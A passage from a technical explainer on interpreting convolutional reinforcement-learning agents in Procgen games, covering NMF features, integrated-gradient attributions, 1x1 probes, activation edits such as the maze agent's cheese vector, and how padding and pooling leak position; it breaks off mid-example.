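NMF doesn't label its features, so to find out what each one meant, the team looked up the frames and cells where it was strongest and cut out the matching patches of the screen. Their generated images had shown only clouds of colour, even after they varied the random jitter, penalised extreme colours and targeted combinations of channels instead of single ones.

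The team thought the network's shortcuts for recognising objects work on frames from the game but behave unpredictably on other images. Patches from real frames avoid this problem, although a few patches may not show everything a feature responds to.

### Factorising attributions

The activation features were interpretable, but many had little to do with success in the game. Of the 16 features the team labelled for layer 2b, 12 marked things like walls, platform ends, box edges and the edge of the screen, while the other four involved coins, buzzsaws or moving characters.

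The team got more useful features by factorising attributions, which estimate how much each activation raised or lowered the value estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients. Let $A$ be the layer's activations and $F$ the rest of the network, from that layer to the value estimate. The attributions are

$$A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The formula scales all the activations up from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each activation by its average gradient. The results add up to $F(A) - F(0)$, so they account for the whole difference between this value estimate and the one for a layer of zeros.

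Suppose $F$ multiplies two activations, 2 and 3. Halfway along the path from zero, at 1 and 1.5, the gradient is (1.5, 1), which is also its average over the whole path. The attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the correct total of 6. Using only the gradient at the end of the path, (3, 2), would give attributions of 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the correct total.

Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows before applying NMF. With just four features, they found one for buzzsaws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for players or enemies moving right. None of the 16 activation features was specific to enemies moving left.

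The attributions were also concentrated in few places. In one hand-picked frame, ten position–channel pairs accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. The channels here are the four NMF features, so a 32×32 grid would have 4,096 pairs. The team described this concentration as typical but gave a figure only for that frame.

The maps also helped reveal errors. The value estimate once rose from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network responded to a curved yellow-brown background shape as if it were a coin. A test with only real coins would have missed this error.

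The sign of an attribution is less reliable than its position. In the hand-picked frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution in one cell and a negative one in the next. The team's best guess was that correlated objects caused this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

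Attribution to the value estimate can also miss a channel that affects only the agent's choice of action. Integrated gradients work for any output, so someone who wants to change an agent's route could apply them to an action's score instead.

### 1x1 probes

A probe is useful when a researcher can define a feature exactly but doesn't know which channels carry it. A 1x1 probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label for each cell from the channel values at that cell. If $g[i,j]$ is the list of channel values at row $i$ and column $j$, the score for label $k$ is

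$$\ell_k[i,j] = w_k \cdot g[i,j]$$

The weights $w_k$ are the same at every cell, so the probe is a convolution with a 1×1 kernel.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used 1x1 probes on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's architecture differs from IMPALA's, but it also stores activations in grids that line up with the board. For each square, one of the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. With 32 channels and five possible labels, this probe had only 160 weights.

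A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the agent's activations. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and also tried probes whose input included the neighbouring squares. The table gives the average F1 score across the five labels.

| Probe | Activations in the agent's last recurrent layer | Raw board |
|---|---|---|
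| 1x1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| 3x3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Including the neighbours doubled the score on the raw board but added little on the agent's activations. This suggests that most of the information about a square is already in its own cell. In the agent's first recurrent layer, the neighbours helped somewhat more, raising the score from 0.80 to 0.88.

Like NMF, a 1x1 probe relies on the network encoding an object the same way in every cell. If a network encoded a box in one channel on the left of the board and a different channel on the right, no single set of weights could read both cleanly. The maze probe that Oozeer and colleagues trained had separate weights for every cell, so it could have handled such a network.

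For the maze agent, a 1x1 cheese probe would need only 128 weights and a constant. Accuracy would be a misleading score for this probe, because the cheese is in just one of the 256 cells, and a probe that always output "no cheese" would be right 99.6% of the time. Bush and colleagues used F1 instead of accuracy because most of their squares also had the same label.

### Grouping whole cells

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, searched a maze network from the same family without training a probe, first looking at its channels one at a time. In the first layer, they found channels that showed walls, paths and corners, but none that clearly picked out the mouse or the cheese. In a later layer, several channels responded near the mouse, most strongly just below it, but none responded only to the cheese.

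They then treated each cell's channel values as a point in a space with one dimension per channel, and grouped nearby points. They built two tools for this. PixCol colours the maze by group, and NDSP displays the points so that a user can rotate them and correct the groups by hand.

In the first layer, the groups corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. The cheese was therefore recognisable from a combination of channels even though no single channel showed it, so looking at one channel at a time can miss a feature. Finding the cheese this early in the network isn't surprising, because it has its own colour in the image.

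The outer edges and corners of the maze formed groups separate from the inner walls. Trim and Grayston suggest this may be a side effect of convolution. If so, even the first layer doesn't use exactly the same encoding everywhere.

Hierarchical clustering worked well in the first layer but much less well at the layer that contains channel 55, where it put many cells into one large group and left others in groups of one. The figure captions name a convolution inside the same residual block, so it is unclear exactly which activations the figures show. The clustering may have worked less well there because the distance between two cells' activations depends on all 128 channels. The 11 cheese channels may affect that distance too little to separate the cheese, even if each is easy to read by itself.

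### Why an object can line up with one channel

Channel 55 is easy to read because its high values occur where the cheese is and mostly represent the cheese rather than a mixture of objects. Convolution explains why the values match the cheese's position, but not why one channel should represent largely the cheese alone.

To see why, imagine a network with two channels, one for cheese and one for the mouse. At a cell with cheese their values are (1, 0), and at a cell with the mouse they are (0, 1). Now mix the two channels, $a$ and $b$, in the same way at every cell:

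$$a' = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad b' = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}$$

Cheese becomes (0.71, 0.71) and the mouse becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The new channels are just as translation equivariant as the old ones, and their active cells are in the same places, but each channel now responds to both objects. If the next layer is a convolution, its kernels can undo the mixing and leave the network's output unchanged. Nothing about a network made only of convolutions would therefore favor keeping the objects in separate channels.

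A ReLU changes this because it acts on each channel separately. It turns the mouse's mixed values from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), and undoing the mixing now gives (0.5, 0.5), which represents half mouse and half cheese. With a ReLU, it matters which features share a channel, so training can favor some arrangements over others. Researchers say such a network has a privileged basis.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how a ReLU on the hidden layer affects small networks. Without the ReLU, rotating the hidden values gives an identical model. Adding it ties features to individual units, so a person can read the weights directly.

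Pooling has a similar effect. If two objects share a channel and lie in neighbouring cells, max-pooling may keep only the larger response. In the IMPALA network, block 2 max-pools its channels, and each residual block then applies a ReLU to its input. The residual addition is linear, but it only adds matching channels together, so it preserves whatever arrangement of features across channels the max-pooling and ReLU favour.

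Experiments on trained image networks also support this account. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that retraining couldn't undo a random rotation of a network's internal values. Accuracy fell about as much as if the layers before the rotation had never been trained. This means that the individual channels aren't interchangeable with arbitrary mixtures, though it doesn't prove that a person can understand them.

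In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose network has convolutions with and without these operations. Its image encoder has two convolutions and no nonlinearity. Because the encoder has no privileged basis, they had to combine its weights with the next layer's to interpret them. The later layers apply nonlinear functions to each channel, and there the team could label 75 of 96 channels by inspection, without a probe.

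The CoinRun factorisations fit the same explanation. NMF could have returned any non-negative mixture of the 32 channels, but most features were close to a single channel, for both activations and attributions, which we wouldn't expect from convolution alone.

However, both methods may favour single channels. NMF can't return a feature such as "channel 3 minus channel 9", and integrated gradients assign credit channel by channel, so mixing the channels first would change the attributions. A better test might be to train 1x1 probes, which can use any mixture of channels with positive or negative weights, and see whether they also rely on single channels.

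An object doesn't necessarily have exactly one channel. The maze network has at least 11 for the cheese, and NMF might well merge them into one feature because they are active in the same cells. A channel can also respond to several objects, which is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders. The channel numbers don't carry over to other agents. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* found that networks trained from different random starting weights didn't have matching units, so a retrained maze agent may have a cheese channel, but there is no reason to expect it to be channel 55.

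### Testing whether a channel carries location

All of these searches can find activations that vary with an object's position, but the agent may not use them. Mini and colleagues tested their 11 channels by resampling, which replaces activations with those from another maze. They hypothesised that the channels affect behaviour only through the cheese's position. If so, activations from a maze with different walls should work as well as the originals if the cheese is in the same place.

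Mini and colleagues measured the effect at the decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. Across 200 mazes, resampling from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most probable action in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

The 11% means that the channels carry something besides the cheese's position, since otherwise replacing them with values from a maze with the cheese in the same place would change nothing. Nearby walls are a likely influence, because each cell can depend on much of the screen. The mouse's position may be another, because the team used the same saved activations for every position of the mouse. Some of the changes could also be minor, since a tiny disturbance can change the most probable action when two actions are almost equally likely.

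The 40% therefore includes some changes unrelated to the cheese. The gap of 29 percentage points better reflects the effect of the cheese's position. Even a perfect location feature wouldn't produce a change every time, because the old and new positions may require the same first move. Channels outside the 11 may also still encode the original position.

In another version of the test, the team measured the average change in action probabilities over every free square for 30 mazes. As a control, they repeated the test with 11 randomly chosen channels from outside the cheese group.

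| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

These numbers are much smaller partly because they average over the whole maze, including squares where the cheese makes little difference to the best move. The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But replacing the cheese channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese was in the same place. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, thought the results were somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

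The team suspected they had picked channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions in general. Consistent with this, Mini and colleagues found that resampling channel 55 alone changed the action probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and 0.31% when it was elsewhere. For channel 52, which they chose at random, both figures were 0.06%. A fairer control would use channels that influence actions as strongly as the cheese channels but show no sign of tracking the cheese.

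## Editing a location feature and measuring the effect

Resampling fills a channel with values the network computed on another maze. An analyst who knows what a channel marks can also write the values by hand, for example by overwriting one cell to put a marker at one place on the screen. Changing the weights applied to a channel can remove its markers from the whole screen. An analyst can also run the network on two images, store the difference between their activations, and add or subtract it later.

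### Overwriting one cell

Mini and colleagues set a single cell of channel 55 to +5.5 and let the rest of the network run as usual. The agent often ignored the cheese and walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited cell. Because the agent has no memory, the edit has to be repeated on every forward pass (one run of the network from image to output), or it disappears at the next time step.

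The value 5.5 is far above channel 55's normal values, which are usually about 0.6 at the cheese and about −0.2 elsewhere. The team used a larger value because it worked better, and they tuned it by hand on one maze, which Procgen generates from seed 0. Success in that maze is therefore weaker evidence than success in other mazes.

The following example converts a tile to a cell. The target is the tile in column 8, row 8 of a 13×13 maze, counting from 0 at the bottom left.

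1. Smaller mazes sit in the middle of the 25×25 grid. A 13×13 maze has six tiles of padding on each side, so the target is in column 14, row 14 of the full grid.
2. Image rows count from the top, so row 14 becomes 24 − 14 = 10.
3. The column is 14.5 × 0.64 = 9.28 and the row is 10.5 × 0.64 = 6.72. Rounding down gives column 9, row 6 of the activation grid.

The edit sets channel 55 to 5.5 at row 6, column 9, and leaves the other 32,767 activations alone.

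A cell spans about 1.56 tiles on each side, so the edit can't always target a single tile. Here, a two-by-two block of tiles falls in the same cell. At least one of the four must be wall, because four open tiles in a square would form a loop and these mazes have none. The 13×13 maze has 169 tiles but covers only 64 cells, so many targets share an edit with a neighbour. An agent that heads for the tile next to its target may therefore be following the edit as closely as the grid allows.

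Overwriting one cell leaves the real cheese's marker in place, so the agent has two markers to respond to. The team also tried setting channel 55 to 5.6 at the target and −0.2 everywhere else. This redirected the agent about as well as the one-cell edit and made it slightly less drawn to the real cheese, presumably because the cheese had lost its marker in that channel. The cheese still had markers in the other ten. The result suggests that the uneven pattern of negative values in channel 55 isn't needed to redirect the agent.

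Among the cheese channels, editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

### Measuring how well an edit works

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues calculated a normalised path probability for each target square. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along the direct path:

$$P(s_t) = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

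Here $t$ is the number of steps from the start $s_0$ to the target $s_t$, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes the correct action at square $s_i$. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads to each square.

Suppose a target is three steps away and the agent takes the correct actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product is 0.36, and its cube root is 0.71. On a six-step path where each probability occurs twice, the product falls to 0.13, but its sixth root is still 0.71. Without the root, distant targets would score lower even if the agent were just as reliable at every step.

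On a 20-step path, a score of 0.65 means the agent has about 1 chance in 5,500 of walking straight to the target. It may still get there after some wrong steps, so the score isn't a success rate. Taking the root also hides a single bad decision. If the agent takes the correct action with probability 0.99 at 19 squares and 0.01 at one fork, the score is 0.79, even though the agent almost always takes the wrong turn at the fork. The scores are more useful for comparing edits on the same squares than for judging one edit alone.

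The team ran this test on 100 mazes, removing the cheese to reduce variance and targeting every open square in turn. They compared three edits, having tuned the size of each:

- +5.5 in channel 55
- +2.3 in each of the seven channels they considered effective (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113)
- +1.0 in each of the 11 cheese channels

On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. The difference compounds with each step, so on a 20-step path with those scores, the agent would be about four times as likely to walk straight to the target with the 11-channel edit. Raising the value in one channel further didn't make up for leaving out the others.

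An unedited agent already has some chance of reaching each square, so Mini and colleagues divided each score for the seven-channel edit by the unedited agent's score for the same square. On average, the edit helped at every distance from the agent's usual route, although distant targets remained harder to reach.

The baseline may also explain a disagreement about maze size. The average score falls as mazes get larger, but Turner had the impression from watching individual mazes that agents were harder to redirect in smaller ones. Both could be true, because a tiny maze has few wrong turns, so an unedited agent can score well there and the edit has little to change.

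### What the gap to real cheese shows

Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits. The team showed this with a colour map of the maze but didn't give an average score. They concluded that the network probably has ways of tracking cheese besides the 11 channels.

The gap could also come from how they edited those channels. The later layers receive information about the image only through the 128 channels at this point. Replacing all 128 with those from an image with the cheese at the target and the mouse in its current position would make the agent behave exactly as if the cheese were there. An 11-channel edit can therefore have less effect than moving the cheese because the other 117 channels carry some information about the cheese, or because the values written into the 11 differ from those that real cheese would produce.

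The edited values almost certainly differ from real ones, because the edit puts the same +1.0 in one cell of each channel, whereas real markers vary in value and can cover several cells. An analyst could separate the two explanations by copying only the 11 channels' values from an image of the same maze with cheese at the target. Any remaining gap would have to come from the other 117 channels.

### Removing a feature from the whole screen

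Hilton and colleagues wanted their CoinRun agent to fail to detect one kind of object wherever it appeared, so they edited the network's weights. Overwriting cells would be awkward for this, because the objects change position on the screen as the player runs.

They started with a feature that they had found in layer 2b by factorising attributions. The feature is a list $v$ of 32 weights, one for each channel. Let $a$ be the list of 32 channel values at some cell. The part of $a$ that points along $v$ is

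$$\frac{v^\top a}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

Subtracting this part leaves

$$a - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}\,a = Pa, \qquad P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The result contains none of the feature, since $v^\top P a = v^\top a - v^\top a = 0$.

For example, suppose a layer has two channels and $v = (2, 1)$. Then

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

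A cell containing (4, 2), which is twice $v$, becomes (0, 0). But a cell containing (0, 5), which might mark another object, becomes (−2, 4). Removing one feature can therefore disturb another that shares a channel with it. The CoinRun features were mostly close to single channels, so the edit was similar to switching off one channel, which should limit such side effects.

The next layer is a convolution with 5×5 kernels. Let $K_u$ be the 32×32 matrix of weights that it applies at position $u$ within the kernel. Its output at cell $p$ is

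$$b + \sum_u K_u\,a[p+u]$$

Replacing $a$ with $Pa$ turns each term into $K_u P\,a[p+u]$. Hilton and colleagues could therefore get the same result by replacing every $K_u$ with $K_u P$. This takes 25 multiplications by the small matrix $P$ and adds no extra step during play.

Because the layer shares its weights across positions, changing the kernel once removes the feature from all 256 cells of the layer's 16×16 grid. In a dense layer, an analyst would have to multiply 256 separate blocks of weights by $P$ to get the same effect.

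The edit also removes whatever $v$ represents elsewhere on the screen. For instance, the coin feature also responded to the velocity marker in the top left, so removing the feature could affect how the agent controls its jumps.

A pooling layer sits between layer 2b and the edited convolution, and the team found the feature before pooling but removed it after. This makes no difference if $v$ is a single channel, because pooling treats each channel separately, but the removal is only approximate if $v$ is a mixture of channels.

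Second, editing only the next convolution wouldn't be enough in the standard IMPALA network, because the feature could still reach later layers along the residual connections. An analyst would have to edit every convolution that takes the residual sum as input, or apply $P$ to the activations on each forward pass.

Hilton and colleagues removed a buzzsaw feature from one copy of the agent and a feature for left-moving enemies from another. They tested each copy on 10,000 levels and recorded what the player hit when it failed. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

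| Agent | Failed on a buzzsaw | Failed on an enemy moving left | Failed on an enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Both edits raised failures on the intended hazard about thirtyfold. Removing the buzzsaw feature had no clear effect on other failures; one rate, for example, fell from 0.12% to 0.08%, a difference of four levels in 10,000. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also raised failures on right-moving enemies from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies can change direction, so the player may have failed to avoid some of the right-moving enemies while they were still moving left.

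The edited agent still avoided many buzzsaws. Making them invisible raised the failure rate by 31.83 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.39, or 39% as much. The team briefly tried repeating the procedure but couldn't get beyond about 50% of the effect of invisibility without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

The simplified network has no residual connections, so the remaining information must also pass through layer 2b, in combinations of channels that $P$ leaves intact. Of the 16 activation features the team labelled, one responded to buzzsaws and another to buzzsaws or platforms, so removing a single direction may well have left part of the signal behind.

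An analyst can also add the same number to every cell in a channel. Researchers have tried this in Heist, where the agent has several possible targets.

### The cheese vector

An analyst can edit an agent without choosing any channels. Mini and colleagues ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, keeping the mouse at its starting square. They subtracted the second set of activations from the first and called the result the cheese vector. It has 32,768 entries, one for each cell of the 128 channels. If $A$ is the set of activations at a later time step and $c$ is the cheese vector, the edited activations are

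$$A' = A + \alpha c$$

Setting $\alpha = -1$ subtracts the cheese vector. At the starting square, the result is exactly what the network would compute without cheese, since $A_{\text{cheese}} - (A_{\text{cheese}} - A_{\text{none}}) = A_{\text{none}}$. The other squares are more interesting because the team kept using the same vector as the mouse moved.

The subtraction would still be exact at those squares if no cell's receptive field contained both the mouse and the cheese, because the cheese would then change the activations by the same amount wherever the mouse was. But a cell can depend on an area more than 17 tiles wide, so both often fall within the same receptive field, especially when the mouse is near the cheese.

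In each of 100 mazes, the team tested the vector at the decision square, where the path to the cheese branches off. Subtracting it lowered the median probability of stepping toward the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability moved to the path toward the top-right corner, and the probability of other actions barely changed. Adding the vector with $\alpha = +1$ had almost no effect.

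Peli Grietzer, who had found channel 55, suggested that the vector affected whether the network could detect cheese at a particular location. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would do little because the network could already detect the cheese. The team had first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese, but then adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more, which it did not.

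Mini and colleagues found evidence that subtracting the vector works much like hiding the cheese from the agent. They compared subtracting the vector with removing the cheese, and the agent behaved the same way in both cases in seeds 0 and 12. Its behavior differed in seed 7, so hiding the cheese doesn't fully explain the vector's effect.

Grietzer's explanation seems to conflict with the one-cell edit, in which 5.5 worked better than the normal value of about 0.6. If a normal marker is enough for the network to detect cheese, it isn't obvious why a marker nine times as high should help. Perhaps the large value compensates for the missing markers in other channels. The 11-channel edit, which needed only +1.0 in each channel, fits this idea.

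### The top-right vector

Turner looked for a second vector after a colleague doubted that the method worked for anything but cheese. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more drawn to the top right when the highest open square on that side was closer to the corner of the screen. Turner therefore altered a maze by opening a path to the corner, ran the network on the original and altered mazes, and subtracted the original's activations from the altered maze's.

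The paper's formula reverses this subtraction and also removes the cheese from one of the mazes. Turner's description and the caption of the paper's illustration both give the order as altered minus original, so an analyst repeating the experiment should use that order.

In seed 0, the unedited agent tended to settle well below the top-right corner. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 0.5 changed this slightly, and a coefficient of 1 sent the agent to the corner. The agent still behaved fairly sensibly at 10, but at 20 it mostly tried to move down or left wherever it was. In seed 1, a 3×3 maze, adding the vector had no visible effect.

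Subtracting the top-right vector also did almost nothing, which Turner couldn't explain. The cheese vector shows the opposite pattern, since only subtracting it works. Both patterns could depend on whether the original maze already contains what the vector represents. The maze contains the cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector removes something, while adding it supplies nothing new. The maze lacks the open path that the top-right vector represents, so only adding that vector would make a difference.

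If this is right, the results should reverse when the mazes are swapped. Adding the cheese vector to a maze without cheese should attract the agent to where the cheese was, and subtracting the top-right vector should affect the agent's behavior in a maze with a path to the corner. For the maze that supplied the vector, both predictions follow from the algebra at the starting square. An experiment would be needed to find out whether they also hold along the rest of the route.

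The two vectors also work together. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. But these were the successes among several attempts. Turner had failed to find other vectors some months earlier, so there is no reason to expect every pair of images to produce a useful one.

The cheese vector method works on more than one trained network. The maze agent is one of 15 that differ in how far from the top-right corner the cheese could appear during training. Before looking at the other 14, Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the method would work on at least half of them. It worked on nearly all of them, though less cleanly on some. The exception was the agent trained with the cheese always in the corner, which never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking for the vector to change.

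### When a vector works in another maze

The cheese vector from seed 0 also made the agent ignore the cheese in seed 795, which has different walls but cheese in the same place. It had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese is somewhere else. A vector often worked in a new maze if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the original maze.

We would expect this from activations on a grid. The vector contains a fixed number for every cell, with the cheese's markers at the cells where the cheese was. Subtracting it removes the markers in a new maze only if they are in the same cells. If the cheese is on the other side of the maze, the subtraction changes some cells near the old position and leaves the new markers unchanged. A shift of two tiles is only 1.28 cells, and markers can spread over neighbouring cells, so the old and new ones may still overlap.

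Translation equivariance suggests a way around this limit. An analyst could shift every grid in the vector by the number of cells that separates the two cheese positions, then subtract the shifted copy. The match would only be approximate, but if it were close enough, one stored vector could hide cheese almost anywhere on the screen.

Top-right vectors also transferred, with some odd results. The vector from seed 0 worked well in seed 2, but in seed 28 it made the agent go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. When Turner added a vector from seed 1 in the larger maze of seed 60, the agent went to the middle of the maze, probably because small mazes sit in the middle of the screen. The top-right corner of a 3×3 maze is only one tile above and to the right of the centre, so a vector made there may mark that place. If so, the top-right vector is tied to a location, much like the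 cheese vector.

### Does the edit change a goal or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese channels as representations of the agent's goal. When they first posted their results online, a reader asked why they considered channel 55 part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes the channel, and it should also change that belief.

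Mini and colleagues gave two replies. One was that different cheese channels seem to start different computations, each of which makes the agent more likely to seek cheese under slightly different conditions. Each channel would then be a "perceptual gate" to one of those computations, as well as recording a location. Editing channels 42 and 55 had different effects, which supports this view, although the team said they didn't yet understand how later layers used any of the channels.

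The team also replied that by "motivation" they meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place, and that place depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. A channel that marks the cheese belongs to that computation, so editing it counts as changing the motivation. They added that any motivation in a network must consist of simpler operations that don't individually look like motivation.

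The reader accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, a false belief about one object may not lead to predictable behaviour. The team agreed, and said they were more interested in understanding how a trained network's motivations are built than in controlling advanced systems this way.

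The experiments fit the belief reading better. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and it works only when the cheese is in the right place. If the edit changed the agent's desire for cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and it should be possible to increase the desire as well as reduce it. Hilton and colleagues likewise described their edits as making the agent blind to an object rather than indifferent to it.

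The value estimate could also help test whether a marker in channel 55 acts as a belief that cheese is present. If it does, the estimate should rise as the mouse approaches the false marker, because the network would predict a reward there. If the edit only attracts the mouse, the action probabilities could change without that rise. Even a clear rise would be consistent with the team's broader definition of motivation, which includes a belief about the cheese as one part of what makes the mouse seek it.

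### Checking an edit

Before relying on an edit, an analyst should record each channel's normal range over many unedited mazes, then repeat the edit at several strengths within and above that range. An effect that appears only at nine times the normal value could be real, but it is weaker evidence of how the network uses the channel in ordinary play. The analyst should also choose the strength on one set of mazes and measure the effect on another.

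A comparable edit that shouldn't work is also a useful control. For the one-cell edit, this could be the same value written into the same cell of an equally influential channel that doesn't track cheese. For the cheese vector, the team added random numbers of similar size to the activations, which made the agent's behaviour incoherent. That shows the vector isn't just noise, but random numbers lack the vector's structure. The failed transfer from seed 0 to seed 3 is a better control because it used a real cheese vector and changed only whether its location matched.

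The agent's other abilities need checking too. Hilton and colleagues counted failures on each hazard separately, which revealed the extra collisions with right-moving enemies that a total failure rate would have hidden. In Maze, an analyst could place real cheese along the route to an edited target and check that the agent still walks through the corridors without bumping into walls or turning back. This check is needed because an agent that can no longer navigate would also have a low probability of stepping toward the cheese.

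## Why the same edit works in some places and fails in others

An edit to channel 55 writes the same number wherever the target is, but the maze agent walks to some targets and not others. Mini and colleagues measured how far each target lay from the route between the mouse's starting square in the bottom left and the top-right corner, and found that the agent was less likely to walk to targets farther from this route. One might expect a convolutional network to behave more evenly, because a convolution applies the same kernels everywhere.

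Edits seem to fail where cheese itself has little effect on the agent. In 25×25 mazes, the unedited agent very rarely reaches cheese in the bottom-right corner. The unusual size of the edit doesn't explain the failures, because when Mini and colleagues copied the 11 cheese channels from mazes with real cheese in that corner, the agent still usually went to the top right.

An analyst writes the marker into the network after eight of the 15 convolutions and two of the three pooling layers, so those layers can't weaken it. The uneven response to the edit must arise in the later layers, as they combine the marker with what the network has computed about the walls and the mouse.

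### The spacing of the cells

A tile is 0.64 of a cell wide, so equivariance is approximate for every move inside a maze. Some moves are close to a whole number of cells. For example, cheese that moves 11 tiles moves 7.04 cells, so it lands in almost the same part of its new cell as it occupied in the old one.

Because of the spacing, rounding a hand-written marker to a cell can put it up to about 0.8 of a tile from its target. The last pooling layer's windows also overlap, so a lone high cell can appear once, twice or four times in the output, and this number differs between neighbouring cells. The convolutions before the pooling layer blur this difference but may not remove it.

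Both effects repeat every few tiles across the whole maze, so they could make the agent miss one tile and reach the next, but they can't produce a steady decline away from the top-right route.

A similar problem affects pictures of what an agent attends to. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) trained agents on 57 Atari games with an attention mask, a grid of weights showing which parts of the image the network uses. With overlapping convolution windows, the masks often sat beside the objects, and a single object could produce several marks. For example, a window 4 pixels wide that moves 2 pixels at a time produces 31 mask cells across a 64-pixel image. Stretching those cells back to 64 pixels makes each one 2.06 pixels wide instead of 2, so the mask is almost 2 pixels off by the last cell.

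The IMPALA network avoids this growing error because its padding keeps the grids at exactly 32, 16 and 8 cells. In any case, the displacement affects only the picture. It could lead an analyst to edit the wrong cell, but it wouldn't make the agent ignore a marker in the right one.

### Zeros at the edge of the screen

Padding creates a different problem, because it can reveal where an object is. Suppose a kernel copies each cell's right-hand neighbour, so that everything moves one cell to the left:

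```
object in column 1:   1 0 0 0 0   ->   0 0 0 0 0
object in column 3:   0 0 1 0 0   ->   0 1 0 0 0
```

The first object falls off the edge and disappears, so even the largest number in the output differs between the two cases, although that number doesn't encode position.

Kayhan and van Gemert showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) that networks learn to use this effect. They trained a network with one 5×5 kernel, followed by a maximum over all positions, on images with the same patch in either the top left or bottom right. The network told the two locations apart perfectly.

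Deeper networks were then tested on small photographs with a black border. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, could still tell the two locations apart with a border of 128 pixels. Networks with random weights could do this only fairly close to the edge. Networks trained to classify photographs could do it farther from the edge, and those trained on the location task could do it farthest from the edge. A Procgen image is only 64 pixels wide, so no object is more than 32 pixels from an edge.

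*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) also found a surprising amount of position information in commonly used networks. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), traced it to zero padding and reported that networks without padding don't encode position.

Kayhan and van Gemert seem to disagree, since they rank unpadded convolutions as the easiest to exploit for location, but the two groups may be describing different effects. Without padding, a cell depends only on real pixels, so it carries no information about how far away the edge is. However, a 3-wide kernel covers an object in the first column from one position and an object in the middle from three, so the total response can still depend on where the object is.

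Padding therefore lets the maze agent respond differently to cheese in different places. It doesn't explain why the top right should be special, because the bottom left has the same zeros around it.

The agent may not need to know its position on the screen. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, but the weight for a cell's right-hand neighbour can differ from the weight for its left-hand one. A network could therefore learn to favour open corridors above and to the right of the mouse, wherever the mouse is, without breaking translation equivariance.

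### Flattening compared with average pooling

After its last convolution, the IMPALA network flattens its 8×8 grids and passes them to a dense layer. Before the ReLU, unit $k$ of that layer computes

$$z_k = \sum_{c,i,j} W_{k,c,i,j}\,A_{c,i,j} + b_k$$

where $A_{c,i,j}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$. Each cell has its own weight, so a unit can respond strongly to a channel in the top right and ignore the same channel in the bottom left.

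Global average pooling replaces each channel with its mean before the dense layer. On a grid of $H \times W$ cells, the unit then computes

$$z_k = \sum_c V_{k,c}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_{c,i,j}\right) + b_k$$

This is the first formula with the weight fixed at $V_{k,c}/HW$ for every cell of a channel. The example below moves an activation of 4 across a 2×2 grid, with $V = 1$ and no constant.

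```
activations     weights     flattening       average pooling

  4  0           1  0
  0  0           0 -2       4 ×  1 =  4       4 / 4 = 1

  0  0           1  0
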